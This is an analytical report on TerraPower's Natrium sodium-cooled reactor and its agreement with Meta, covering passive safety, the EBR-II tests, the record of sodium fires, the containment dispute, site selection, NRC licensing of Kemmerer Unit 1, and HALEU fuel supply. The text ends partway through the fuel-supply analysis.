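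Two separate systems use air to remove decay heat. In the reactor air cooling system, outside air flows past the guard vessel, warms up and rises through ducts, which draws in more air. This system is always on and does not need fans. The intermediate air cooling system has air-cooled heat exchangers on the second sodium loop and can work with or without power. Inside the vessel, hot sodium rises and cooler sodium sinks, so the coolant keeps moving when the pumps stop. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the safety case does not rely on electricity or operator action. The committee still wanted proof that the natural flow is strong enough and that debris from a storm or other outside event could not block the long air passages.

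The chain reaction also weakens as the reactor heats up. Engineers call this negative reactivity feedback. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away. Three effects cause most of the feedback. Hotter uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons without splitting. The fuel expands lengthways and becomes less dense. The plate that holds the fuel assemblies also expands, which moves them apart and lets more neutrons escape. If the combined effect is negative, the power of an overheated reactor will fall until it produces only as much heat as it loses. This would back up the control rods, which fall into the core under gravity and can also be driven in by motors.

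The best evidence for all this comes from the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), the Idaho reactor that Natrium draws on. On 3 April 1986, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory ran two tests with the reactor at full power and its automatic shutdown disabled. In the first, they cut power to the main coolant pumps. The sodium leaving the core heated up by roughly 200°C in under a minute, but the core then expanded, which shut down the chain reaction, and the temperature fell. In the second, they stopped the plant from removing heat from the sodium pool. The pool warmed slowly, and the reactor's power again dropped to nearly zero. Neither test damaged the fuel, and the operators did not insert the control rods in either.

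EBR-II is a good guide to Natrium but not a full test of it. *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (NRC, 2025) calls EBR-II the most similar earlier reactor because both have metal fuel and a sodium pool, but notes that no single plant has combined all of Natrium's main features. EBR-II produced 62.5 MW of heat, less than a thirteenth of Natrium's output. A larger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its edges, so feedback that depends on neutrons escaping tends to be weaker.

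TerraPower's early analysis considered a loss of pump power and the accidental withdrawal of one control rod, both without a shutdown. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, TerraPower expected that some fuel rods could fail and release their gas, but that the fuel would not melt and the sodium would not boil. That would be an acceptable result for such an unlikely accident, though worse than what happened at EBR-II. If both pumps seized at once, or several rods came out together, melting or boiling would be possible. TerraPower plans to make these events less likely with an interlock on the rods and a pump design that lets sodium flow past a seized rotor. At the time of the letter, it had not classed the interlock as safety equipment but planned to review that decision.

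The committee also asked TerraPower to calculate how far the reactor is from having positive feedback, in which extra heat would raise its power. That margin depends on how thousands of fuel rods bend and press against each other as they warm, which is hard to model. This doesn't mean that positive feedback is likely. But the 1986 tests used a core of a different size and shape, so TerraPower will have to show with its own calculations and tests that the feedback isn't positive.

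### Sodium fires and the record of earlier reactors

Sodium burns in air and reacts with concrete. It also reacts violently with water, producing hydrogen that can explode. If the burning sodium comes from the reactor pool, the smoke is radioactive. Natrium's designers fill the space above the sodium with an inert gas, put leak detectors around the plant and give the most important vessels a second wall.

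Earlier sodium reactors have had a poor record, for several different reasons:

- Fermi 1, near Detroit, partly melted two fuel assemblies in October 1966. A loose piece of zirconium had blocked the flow of sodium to them. Little radioactivity escaped from the plant, which restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.
- Monju, in Japan, had a sodium fire in December 1995 after a temperature sensor broke in its second sodium loop. It was out of action for over 14 years, partly because the operator had hidden video of the damage. It restarted briefly in 2010, and the government gave up on it in 2016 after about 250 days of operation in all.
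- Superphénix, in France, was a full-size plant of about 1,200 MW that started up in the mid-1980s. A sodium leak in its fuel storage tank, air getting into the sodium, and long legal and political disputes kept it shut for much of its life. It produced less than a tenth of the electricity it could have made before France closed it in the late 1990s.

Fermi 1, which also had metal fuel, is the most awkward of these for the safety case because the EBR-II tests did not cover blocked assemblies. When all the pumps stop, the whole core heats up and the feedback is strong, but when something blocks only one or two assemblies, the rest of the core stays at its normal temperature and the reactor may keep running while a small part of it melts. Later reactors have generally addressed this by using assemblies with several inlets and detecting blockages quickly.

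Monju and Superphénix matter more as evidence about reliability than about safety. Neither harmed the public, but a company that bought power from either would have received very little of it. For Meta, unreliable supply may be a bigger risk than an accident. Russia's BN-600 is a more hopeful example. According to Camacho, it had 14 sodium fires in its first 17 years, had no leaks from 1995 to 2017, and was still producing power after 45 years. A sodium plant can evidently have fires and still be useful if its owner is willing to repair it and keep running it. But an American owner and regulator would probably tolerate far fewer fires than Russia did.

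Katy Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the US Department of Energy, told Camacho that sodium fires are rarely catastrophic because they start from slow leaks rather than high-pressure explosions. Levesque said that TerraPower had studied sodium reactors around the world and had arranged the plant so that "sodium and water are never in the same building". This is largely true for the power systems because Natrium's steam generators contain only water and salt. In Monju and Superphénix, a leak in a steam generator could bring water into direct contact with sodium.

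Levesque's statement does not hold for used fuel. The NRC staff point out that the fuel is moved from storage in sodium to water, so any sodium left on it could react. TerraPower washes the assemblies first to prevent this. The staff also report that in TerraPower's preliminary risk analysis, accidents during fuel handling posed the greatest risk of a radioactive release, ahead of accidents in the reactor.

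The heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt is the component most likely to determine whether the first Natrium plant runs reliably. Hot sodium would react strongly if it mixed with the nitrate salt, which supplies oxygen to whatever burns in it. Engineers have long experience with sodium-to-sodium heat exchangers and with salt equipment in solar plants, but none with running a sodium-to-salt heat exchanger in a power plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called this part "one of the least mature elements of the plant". TerraPower was still studying how the materials behave, how much energy a reaction would release, and how to detect and isolate leaks. The NRC staff proposed a permit condition requiring updates on that work. A bad leak might not threaten the core, since the reactor air cooling system does not use the salt, but it could stop the plant for months.

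### The dispute over containment

Most power reactors have a containment building, usually a thick shell of steel and reinforced concrete, to hold in steam and radioactive material if the coolant system breaks. Natrium uses what the NRC calls functional containment, a series of barriers that together must keep any release within legal limits. For the core, these are the steel fuel tubes, the boundary around the sodium pool, and the part of the reactor building just above the reactor's lid. Casks, tanks and ventilation systems are among the barriers for fuel outside the reactor.

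Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning science group, objects strongly to this. In the group's *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), he argues that the sodium can catch fire, that instabilities in the core could cause a rapid rise in power, and that the plant has no physical containment to hold any radioactive material that escapes. He calls the plant a "Cowboy Chernobyl". He also says the NRC finished its review too fast by putting off unsolved problems until TerraPower applies for an operating licence.

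The NRC staff accepted the approach for the construction permit partly because the plant runs at low pressure and they saw no credible event that would pressurise it. There is therefore less force to push radioactive material out than in an ordinary reactor. Sodium also traps much of the iodine and caesium that damaged fuel would release. TerraPower says it chose the barriers by calculating the dose from each accident in its safety analysis and checking it against the limits. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the barriers share many features with the containments of earlier sodium reactors, including leak limits and regular tests. However, Natrium allows higher leak rates and treats some of the outer barriers as non-safety equipment. The barriers are therefore weaker than those of earlier designs, but Lyman's phrase "lacks a physical containment structure" is too strong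 if it suggests that nothing surrounds the reactor.

Whether they are strong enough depends on which accidents TerraPower has to plan for. Designers of earlier sodium reactors considered an accident in which the fuel melts and collects in a shape that speeds up the chain reaction, and the burst of energy throws sodium out of the vessel. The low-pressure argument does not account for that burst. TerraPower excludes this accident because it expects to show that the accident is too unlikely to count. Metal fuel makes it less likely than oxide fuel does, and using no plutonium reduces the rise in reactivity if sodium boils away. These are good reasons, and with the expected negative feedback they make the comparison with Chernobyl seem unfair, because the reactor there gained power as its coolant boiled and its operators had disabled safety systems during a test.

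TerraPower has not yet finished supporting its claim about likelihood. Its preliminary risk analysis covered failures inside the plant but not earthquakes, fires, floods or high winds, which the NRC expects in the final version. Outside events like these are the most likely to break several safety systems at once. TerraPower has told the advisory committee that it will examine any accident with an estimated chance of at least one in ten million a year, and any accident, however unlikely, that would give a very large dose (over 1,000 rem in 30 days) at the site boundary. As of November 2025, it had not found an accident with a dose that large. The committee thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could justify the design, and supported the construction permit on that basis.

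Lyman's best argument is that the question of containment may be settled too late, because nobody could easily add a containment building to a half-built plant. He quotes the NRC staff as writing that they "did not come to a final determination" on whether the containment is adequate, because the design and analysis were preliminary. US rules allow this because a construction permit does not approve the design, and TerraPower has to prove its case before it can load fuel. But if the final analysis went badly, the NRC would have to choose between accepting weaker protection and demanding changes to a nearly finished plant that might cost billions.

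Meta's units are copies of the Kemmerer plant. To deliver power in 2032, TerraPower would have to start building them before the NRC has ruled on Kemmerer's containment, so a late change to the containment design would affect all of Meta's units. British regulators may find problems sooner. They began assessing the Natrium design in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026), and their process aims to settle such questions before anyone commits to building.

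## Choosing sites and licensing the reactors

TerraPower needs a site before it can apply to the NRC to build Meta's first two reactors, because each application covers one plant in one place. In January 2026 TerraPower wrote that the companies aimed to identify a site for the two-reactor plant "in the coming months". As of early December, neither company appears to have named one. They may have chosen a site privately, since developers often keep quiet until they control the land. But an application would have revealed the location, so TerraPower presumably hasn't filed one.

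### The candidates

Cheyenne, Wyoming, is the only place that anyone at either company has publicly tied to the Meta agreement. On the day of the announcement, Andrew Richards, TerraPower's vice-president of government affairs, said that Wyoming was "on the list" (Madison, 2026, *TerraPower-Meta Deal Could Bring Advanced Nuclear Plant To Cheyenne*). Meta is building a large data centre on 900 acres it owns in the south of the city. Asked by the reporter whether being close to it would help Cheyenne's chances, Richards said it would be "favorable", but his answer does not commit TerraPower to anything. The mayor, Patrick Collins, said he had always thought someone would eventually look at nuclear power there, but that the subject had not come up until then.

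Utah and Kansas are also candidates, under agreements that TerraPower signed before the Meta deal. In August 2025 it agreed with Utah's energy office and Flagship Companies, a land developer, to look for sites in Utah. Power Magazine reported that Flagship would supply maps of land parcels, ownership records and terrain data. The memorandum is not binding, and the partners hoped for preliminary recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TerraPower was still searching nationwide in January, so either the recommendations were late or they did not settle where to build Meta's reactors. A month after the Utah agreement, TerraPower signed a similar one in Kansas with the state's commerce department and Evergy, a utility with over 1.7 million customers in Kansas and Missouri.

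| Place | Who raised it | Basis | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | A TerraPower vice-president, January 2026 | An interview | Western |
| Utah | TerraPower, the state energy office and Flagship, August 2025 | A non-binding memorandum | Western |
| Kansas | TerraPower, Evergy and the state commerce department, September 2025 | A memorandum to explore sites | Eastern |

Kansas gets less attention than Cheyenne, but its case appears at least as strong. The utility Evergy could own the plant, connect it to the grid and sell the power, and it already supplies a Meta data centre in Kansas City, Missouri. By contrast, no utility signed the Utah memorandum.

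Utah has been the most active of the three since then. In August 2026 Weber County held a nuclear power symposium. *Weber County's inland port needs electricity* (Lipkin, 2026) describes it as part of the state's effort to win residents over. In October Gates showed the governors of Utah, Idaho and Wyoming around a nuclear plant under construction, presumably Kemmerer (Winslow, 2026, *Utah, Idaho and Wyoming's governors tour a nuclear power plant under construction*). In December the US Department of Energy picked Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee as possible hosts for a federal nuclear campus (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*). These events show that Utah wants reactors, but not that Meta has chosen the state.

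### What decides a site

TerraPower's choice of Kemmerer in 2021 best shows how it picks sites. According to Power Magazine, the main reasons were the likelihood of getting a licence, access to infrastructure and the needs of the grid. The site lies between Wyoming's wind farms and the cities of northern Utah.

A dual-unit plant needs a 1,000 MW grid connection to sell its peak output. With a 690 MW connection, it could run steadily but could not use its heat store to raise output further. Old coal plants attract developers because they already have power lines, but the one at Kemmerer had a capacity of only 448 MW, so a similar site would need new lines for two reactors. Building them can take years, and the developer can't start until the grid operator has studied how the new plant would affect the rest of the network.

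Two reactors at full power would produce about 990 MW of waste heat. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 35,000 cubic metres of water a day. TerraPower advertises Natrium as needing much less water than ordinary reactors, which is consistent with its higher efficiency. An ordinary plant with the same electrical output and 31% efficiency would produce 1,536 MW of waste heat, so Natrium needs roughly a third less water. That is still a lot of water in Utah or Wyoming, where a developer generally has to acquire water rights from someone else. Cooling with air alone would avoid this need but reduce output on hot days.

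**Geology.** The NRC must be satisfied that the ground can support the reactor and that the design can withstand local earthquakes. Some of this work continues after the NRC approves a site. At Kemmerer, TerraPower must map the rock and soil in the pits it digs for safety-related structures and tell the NRC when the results are ready to inspect. Natrium's seismic isolation system, which reduces the shaking that reaches the core, should make more sites usable. Each site still needs its own study, and this would probably take more work near Salt Lake City, which lies beside a major fault, than in most of Kansas.

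Radiant Industries planned a factory for very small reactors in Bar Nunn, Wyoming, but moved the project to Tennessee partly because of local opposition. Betsey Hale, who runs Cheyenne's economic development organisation, mentioned this when Madison asked about a Natrium plant. "Do we truly have an appetite?" she asked. The head of the state's chamber of commerce expected most residents to be in favour.

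Kemmerer is some evidence for the optimists, because nobody there formally challenged the application. But it is a town of under 3,000 people with a retiring coal plant, so the jobs matter more there. *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (Nuclear News, 2026) lists about 1,600 construction jobs and 250 permanent ones. Cheyenne already has a data centre boom and needs the work less. Its residents may also think the reactors benefit Meta rather than them. The local electricity tariff could ease that concern, since it requires data centres to pay the full cost of their effect on the power system.

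**State policy.** A Natrium developer depends on the state more than most reactor developers do, because the state oversees most of the plant. Wyoming's Industrial Siting Council approved everything at Kemmerer outside the NRC's jurisdiction in January 2025, more than a year before the federal permit, so state officials would have experience with Natrium if a developer proposed a second plant there. Utah's Operation Gigawatt policy aims to double the state's power production by 2035. A developer can expect help there, but Utah's agencies have never dealt with a commercial reactor.

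If speed matters most, Wyoming looks like the easiest choice. The NRC's environmental review for Kemmerer also compared it with two other Wyoming sites, Naughton 12 and Jim Bridger 22, and found neither clearly better or worse for the environment. TerraPower therefore has a little data on both sites, but such a comparison is much less detailed than the study an application needs. Meta may also care more about which of its data centres the plant can help supply than about speed.

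### How the NRC licensed Kemmerer Unit 1

TerraPower chose the traditional two-step licensing route, known as Part 50 after the regulations that govern it. The NRC first grants a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and later decides whether to grant an operating licence for the final design. A combined licence under Part 52 would cover both construction and operation, but the company would need a nearly complete design before applying.

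The process at Kemmerer went as follows:

1. **Preparation.** TerraPower spent years sending the NRC technical papers and answering questions before it applied. The staff held a public meeting in Kemmerer in November 2023 and checked a draft for gaps.
2. **Application.** TerraPower applied on 28 March 2024 on behalf of US SFR Owner, a subsidiary it created to own the plant. Levesque told Power Magazine that the application ran to 14,000 pages. The NRC accepted it for review in May.
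3. **Chance to object.** In June 2024 the NRC invited anyone affected to request a hearing. Nobody did.
4. **Environmental review.** The staff published a draft in June 2025, took public comments and issued the final statement in October. They expected small effects in most areas and moderate ones on wildlife habitat and historic sites. The effects on the local economy and services were moderate to large, as one would expect with so many workers arriving in a small town.
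5. **Safety review.** The staff finished their final safety evaluation at the start of December 2025, after the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had written in support of the permit.
6. **Mandatory hearing.** The law requires a hearing on every construction permit for a power reactor, even an unopposed one. The commissioners sent the staff and the company nine questions and received written answers in January 2026.
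7. **Decision.** The commissioners voted to authorise the permit on 4 March 2026, and the staff issued it on 9 March.

Many reports date the permit to 4 March, but the NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit* (2026) confirms the later date. The difference has no practical effect because TerraPower did not start building the nuclear part of the plant until April.

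According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, the commissioners considered whether the staff's review was complete enough and its findings reasonable, without repeating the technical work. They also had to find that TerraPower could reasonably supply the missing technical information later, and that its research would probably settle the open safety questions before construction ended. They wrote that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower could have asked the NRC to approve particular design features at this stage but chose not to.

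The staff also granted four exemptions, mostly because the existing rules assume a water-cooled reactor. One concerns the emergency cooling analysis, and another concerns the rules for preventing an accidental chain reaction in stored fuel. A third changes how the company shows it can pay for the plant, and the last lets it use a newer method to decide which equipment counts as safety-related.

TerraPower still needs an operating licence, for which it must submit a final safety analysis of the plant as built, and the NRC must carry out further safety and environmental reviews. If the NRC took 18 months to review the application, TerraPower would have to apply by the end of February 2029 to have a licence on 30 August 2030, the earliest completion date in the permit. The unsettled questions about containment and passive cooling make it wise to apply earlier.

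### The claims about a "first ever" permit

Several organisations described the Kemmerer permit as a first, and they did not all mean the same thing.

In its press release, the NRC (2026) called Kemmerer the first commercial reactor it had approved for construction in nearly a decade, and the first approval of a non-light-water reactor in more than 40 years. (Light water is ordinary water, which cools every commercial reactor now running in the United States.) The commissioners' order describes the permit more narrowly, as the first Part 50 permit for a commercial non-light-water power reactor in over 50 years. The two periods are compatible, but the order's is more precise. World Nuclear News used the 40-year figure in *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.

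The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) goes further and calls it the first such permit "ever issued by the NRC". This may be true, but only because the NRC dates from 1975. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued permits for the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 in 1956 and the gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado in 1968.

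TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* (2026) describes the permit as the "first ever" for an advanced, commercial-scale plant and does not mention the NRC's age. The earlier Fort St. Vrain plant had a capacity of about 330 MW, close to Natrium's 345 MW, so the claim is true only if "advanced" means a recent design.

Three other recent permits for reactors without water cooling came before Kemmerer's, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). All three were for test reactors, two for Kairos Power and one for Abilene Christian University. The same article gives the previous commercial-scale approval as Turkey Point in Florida, in 2018. That was a combined licence, and the owner has not built anything under it.

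### What a second plant can reuse

TerraPower applied for a permit for Kemmerer 28 months after choosing the site in November 2021, and received it almost two years later. At that pace, a site named in January 2027 would have a permit in 2031, a year before Meta hopes to receive power. So the 2032 date depends on the second application being much faster than the first.

| Part of the application | What TerraPower can reuse | What needs new work |
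|---|---|---|
| Reactor design | The preliminary safety analysis and the answers to the staff's questions | Any design changes, and the effects of having two reactors on one site |
| Methods of analysis | Topical reports that the staff have reviewed | Proof that the new plant meets the conditions attached to each report |
| Site safety | The methods | Studies of earthquakes, floods, storms, soil and nearby hazards |
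| Environment | The description of the plant and its emissions | A new review, with consultation and a comparison of alternatives |
| Owner | Little, unless a TerraPower subsidiary owns the plant again | Evidence that the owner has the skills and money |
| Hearing | Nothing | A new chance to object, and a new decision by the NRC |

Topical reports are probably the most useful item. Each covers one subject, such as a method for calculating how the fuel behaves, and a company can cite it in later applications without another NRC review of the method. NRC staff reviewed 13 of them alongside the Kemmerer application. The staff attached limits or conditions to each report and left some of these to be addressed at the operating licence stage, so a second applicant would also take on that unfinished work.

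The NRC has not approved the Natrium design itself, so TerraPower can't cite an approval for Meta's reactors. It can submit much the same analysis to reviewers who already know it, which should save a lot of time, but they would be free to raise new questions. Kemmerer's operating licence would be a much stronger precedent, but it will probably come too late for Meta's first two units.

The NRC reported that its safety review of Hermes 2, Kairos Power's second project, used 60% fewer staff resources than its review of the first, Hermes, according to Power Magazine. The reduction for Meta's Natrium reactors will probably be smaller, because Hermes 2 shares a site in Tennessee with Hermes, while Meta's reactors will be somewhere new.

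The environmental review for Kemmerer shows why site-specific work is hard to speed up. In February 2025 the NRC's staff concluded that construction would damage two archaeological sites. TerraPower paid for more archaeological digging that spring, redesigned a car park and moved a corridor for pipes and cables. The staff then changed their finding to no adverse effect, and the state's historic preservation office agreed in August. The NRC also consulted 29 Native American tribes. Another site would have its own archaeology, wildlife and neighbours, and applicants normally need at least a year of weather measurements from the site.

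TerraPower should at least be able to cover both reactors in one application. The NRC allowed this for Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors that X-energy and the chemicals company Dow plan to build in Texas.

### Faster reviews and the objections to them

The NRC originally expected to finish the Kemmerer safety evaluation in August 2026, 27 months after accepting the application. Sources disagree about how early it finished. The staff claim nine months, and the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* gives about eight, both counting to the end of the safety evaluation. Nuclear News gives five because it counts to the commissioners' vote. The often-quoted figure of 18 months also covers only the staff's review. TerraPower waited just over 23 months from application to permit.

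Several changes should make later reviews faster:

- The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to license advanced reactors more efficiently, building on a 2019 law that called for new rules suited to them.
- Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, led to deadlines of 12 to 18 months for licensing decisions. New reactors get the longer limit.
- On 3 March 2026, the day before the Kemmerer vote, the NRC proposed to start contested hearings earlier, finish them within a few months, reduce the exchange of evidence beforehand and speed up appeals. It finalised a rule on time limits for these hearings by the end of October, according to a report linked by Martucci (2026), in *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*.

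These changes would have saved only four or five months at Kemmerer. Nobody contested the application, and the mandatory hearing took about ten weeks from public notice to vote. The hearing rule would matter much more if residents or campaigners challenged Meta's plant. Long Mott suggests that the NRC can now handle such a challenge quickly. Martucci reports that the Long Mott permit took under 18 months, a record for a contested application. The NRC issued it on 9 November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*). TerraPower took 28 months between choosing Kemmerer and applying. No federal deadline applies to that stage, and shortening it would help Meta more than any of the new rules.

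Critics such as Lyman think the NRC is already moving too fast and postponing hard questions. A paper that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in December 2025 gives this criticism some further support. The staff sent the agency's lawyers only the chapters they thought carried the most risk, and marked others as needing no legal review. The environmental statement was about a third of the usual length.

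The staff answered that they had worked faster "without shortcutting any safety aspects". They credited a small core team, shorter documents and frequent audits, in which reviewers examine a company's calculations directly instead of exchanging formal letters. They also said the shorter environmental statement was easier for the public to read. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, called the review both faster and rigorous, and noted that the NRC had done this without major changes to its regulations. TerraPower partly credited Trump's executive orders, although the staff wrote that the review was outside the scope of Order 14300.

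The NRC's answer is convincing about the paperwork. A short environmental statement can be a good one, and skipping legal review mainly raises the risk of losing in court, which was low at Kemmerer because nobody had intervened. The answer is less convincing about the postponed questions, because the NRC would already find it hard to refuse a licence to a finished plant, and deadlines will add to the pressure to grant one.

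### Filings that would show progress

An early sign of progress on Meta's first two units would be a named site, ideally with a county, a landowner and a utility. A request for a grid connection might appear even sooner, since grid operators generally publish lists of proposed plants, though often without the developer's name. Letters to the NRC about a new Natrium site would follow, along with a public meeting near the site. At Kemmerer, that meeting took place less than five months before the application.

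Once TerraPower applies, the NRC should decide within about two months whether to accept the application, and then publish a review schedule. That schedule will be a better guide to the delivery date than anything the companies have announced. A petition for a hearing could mean delay. Even a permit would not mean that construction was about to start. Dow, for example, isn't expected to make its final decision on Long Mott before 2028, Martucci reports.

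The NRC's *Construction Permit* for Kemmerer requires TerraPower to submit three reports by 31 December 2026. The first covers research on the sodium-salt heat exchanger, and the second covers tests of how materials hold up under heat, radiation and corrosion. Both are annual. The third must assess every way important components could degrade. If the annual reports show that the heat exchanger's design is still unsettled in 2027 or 2028, Meta's units will have the same problem.

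The operating licence application will be the most important filing for Kemmerer, and it would be a clear sign of delay if TerraPower had not submitted it by early 2029. The permit expires on 28 February 2031, the latest completion date it allows. TerraPower kept its target of starting service in 2031 after Bechtel left the project, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026). If construction is going to run past the February expiry date, the company will have to ask the NRC for an extension and explain why it needs one.

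## Obtaining the fuel

Edwin Lyman estimates that a Natrium reactor needs 15 to 20 tonnes of HALEU to start and about 3.6 tonnes a year after that. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *ASP Isotopes to provide HALEU to TerraPower* (2024) repeats these estimates. Centrus Energy, the only American company enriching HALEU, was making about 0.9 tonnes a year in mid-2026. At that rate, it would need 17 to 22 years to make enough to start one reactor.

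### Why Natrium needs HALEU

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most reactors run on fuel with up to 5%. The Department of Energy defines HALEU as uranium with between 5% and 19.75%. The range stops just short of 20% because international rules class uranium at or above that level as highly enriched, the category that includes weapons material. Natrium needs fuel near the top of the HALEU range because fast neutrons are less likely than slow ones to split uranium-235. TerraPower can't switch to ordinary fuel later. Levesque said in 2021 that Natrium would use HALEU "for the life of the plant", according to Power Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction*.

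### From the mine to the reactor

1. **Mining.** A kilogram of 19.75% uranium takes about 42 kg of natural uranium, if the waste still contains 0.25% uranium-235. A first core would therefore need roughly 630 to 850 tonnes. World mines produce around 60,000 tonnes a year, so ore is not the bottleneck. TerraPower has an agreement with Uranium Energy Corporation to explore using uranium from Wyoming, Nuclear Engineering International reported.
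2. **Conversion.** A chemical plant turns the mined uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when heated. TerraPower does not appear to have named a supplier for this stage. The United States has one such plant, in Metropolis, Illinois, and allied countries have others.
3. **Enrichment.** Centrifuges spin the gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. TerraPower's partners are Centrus, which has a plant in Piketon, Ohio, and ASP Isotopes, which plans one at Pelindaba in South Africa.
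4. **Conversion to metal.** The French company Framatome has built a pilot line in Richland, Washington. In November 2025 it produced its first uranium metal "pucks" there, according to TerraPower (2025). They were made of depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and can't sustain a chain reaction. Framatome will need a more secure plant to do the same with HALEU. The pilot line also starts from uranium oxide, so someone has to turn the UF6 into oxide first.
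5. **Fabrication.** Global Nuclear Fuel–Americas, a GE subsidiary, is to make the finished fuel in Wilmington, North Carolina. The partners announced the facility in 2022 as a joint investment of more than $200 million, but do not appear to have published its output or a start date. The NRC also has to accept the fuel. In Wilson (2026), in *Licensing of the Natrium Reactor and Construction Update*, a set of TerraPower slides, an addition to the fuel qualification plan is still among the planned filings.
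6. **Transport.** With these partners, uranium enriched in Ohio would go to Washington state, then to North Carolina, and then to Wyoming. HALEU can start a chain reaction in smaller amounts than ordinary fuel, so each package has to hold less or include material that absorbs neutrons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Impact Statement for the Construction Permit Application for Kemmerer Power Station* covers shipments of fresh HALEU fuel to the site.

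### The loss of Russian supply

TerraPower originally planned to buy its first core from Russia. In 2022 the Russian state company TENEX was the only commercial source of the metallic HALEU that Natrium needs. TerraPower gave up on buying from Russia after the invasion of Ukraine that February. In December it announced that Kemmerer Unit 1 would be at least two years late, and the target moved from 2028 to 2030. Power Magazine attributes the delay mainly to fuel, though TerraPower also applied for its construction permit later than planned.

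Russia is very unlikely to become an option again in time. In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers possible only until the end of 2027.

TerraPower had an American alternative in development, but it was small and behind schedule. In 2020 TerraPower joined Centrus in a government-backed project to show that 16 centrifuges at Piketon could make HALEU by 2022. Production began in October 2023, and by mid-2025 Centrus had made about 900 kg.

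### What has replaced it

The first replacement is the government's stock. Fifteen companies asked the Department of Energy for HALEU in 2025, and it made conditional commitments to five, including TerraPower. Utility Dive reported that the material would come from the agency that manages US nuclear weapons and from other federal reserves, and that Congress had told the department to make at least 21 tonnes available. That is barely more than one Natrium core. Kairos Power turned its commitment into a final contract in January 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Kairos Power finalizes contract on HALEU for Hermes* (2026). TerraPower does not appear to have announced a final contract or an amount.

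The government is also paying for new enrichment plants. On 5 January 2026, four days before the Meta agreement, the Department of Energy (2026) awarded $2.7 billion over ten years, with payments tied to milestones. Of this, $1.8 billion is for HALEU, split equally between a Centrus subsidiary and General Matter, a newer company. The other $900 million went to Orano for ordinary low-enriched uranium, which may help HALEU supply a little because enrichers can use it as the starting material.

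Centrus signed the final contract for its award in mid-2026. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026), Centrus plans to make 12 tonnes of HALEU a year, with the first new capacity running by 2029, and had made more than 1,900 kg by June. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) questioned whether Centrus had produced the last 1,000 kg. Another year of production at 900 kg would account for nearly all of that amount, so the total is probably right. But Centrus reports its output as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and if the figures refer to the weight of the compound, about a third of that weight is fluorine.

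If 16 centrifuges make 0.9 tonnes a year, making 12 tonnes a year would take about 213, plus more to enrich the starting material. *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Hupp, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 Centrus had finished its first newly manufactured centrifuge and begun producing HALEU for commercial use.

TerraPower will also have to compete for that output. Its 2023 memorandum of understanding with Centrus was meant to secure fuel in time for Kemmerer's 2030 date (TerraPower (2023)), but the two companies do not appear to have announced a firm purchase since. Oklo has gone further, and Centrus is to supply up to five of its reactors, with deliveries from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). Oklo's Ohio campus is also part of Meta's plans, so two of Meta's suppliers want fuel from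 the same plant.

General Matter plans to build its plant in Paducah, Kentucky, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE awards USD2.7 billion to strengthen US uranium enrichment*. TerraPower has not named the company as a supplier.

TerraPower's largest agreement is with ASP Isotopes. It includes a loan towards the Pelindaba plant, a first core for Kemmerer, and up to 150 tonnes of HALEU from 2028 to 2037, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower and ASP Isotopes agree on loan and HALEU supply terms*. Deliveries in 2028 look close to impossible. In October 2026, ASP's subsidiary and South Africa's state nuclear company were still setting out plans to build a test bench and then a commercial plant (World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026)). ASP has considered both centrifuges and lasers, but when it signed initial terms with TerraPower in 2024,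 nobody had used lasers to enrich uranium for a commercial market. South Africa also had no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that year, and the lack of one would restrict exports of American nuclear material and equipment to the plant.

The European enricher Urenco is a more experienced supplier, but its HALEU plant in Capenhurst, England, is not due to open until 2031 (Patel, 2026, *Blykalla Secures World's First HALEU Enrichment Contract*). Its customer there, the Swedish company Blykalla, must supply its own uranium. TerraPower has announced no contract with Urenco.

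### How much the Meta units would need

Nine units (Kemmerer Unit 1 and Meta's eight) would need 135 to 180 tonnes for their first cores and 32.4 tonnes a year for reloads. The table below compares cumulative need with announced output, on these assumptions:

- Lyman's figures apply to every unit, and all the fuel is enriched to about the same level.
- HALEU for a first core has to leave the enrichment plant about two years before commercial operation, to allow for the later stages. Operation starts in 2031 at Kemmerer, in 2032 at Meta's first two units and in 2035 at the other six.
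- HALEU for reloads starts leaving the plant in the year a unit begins operating.
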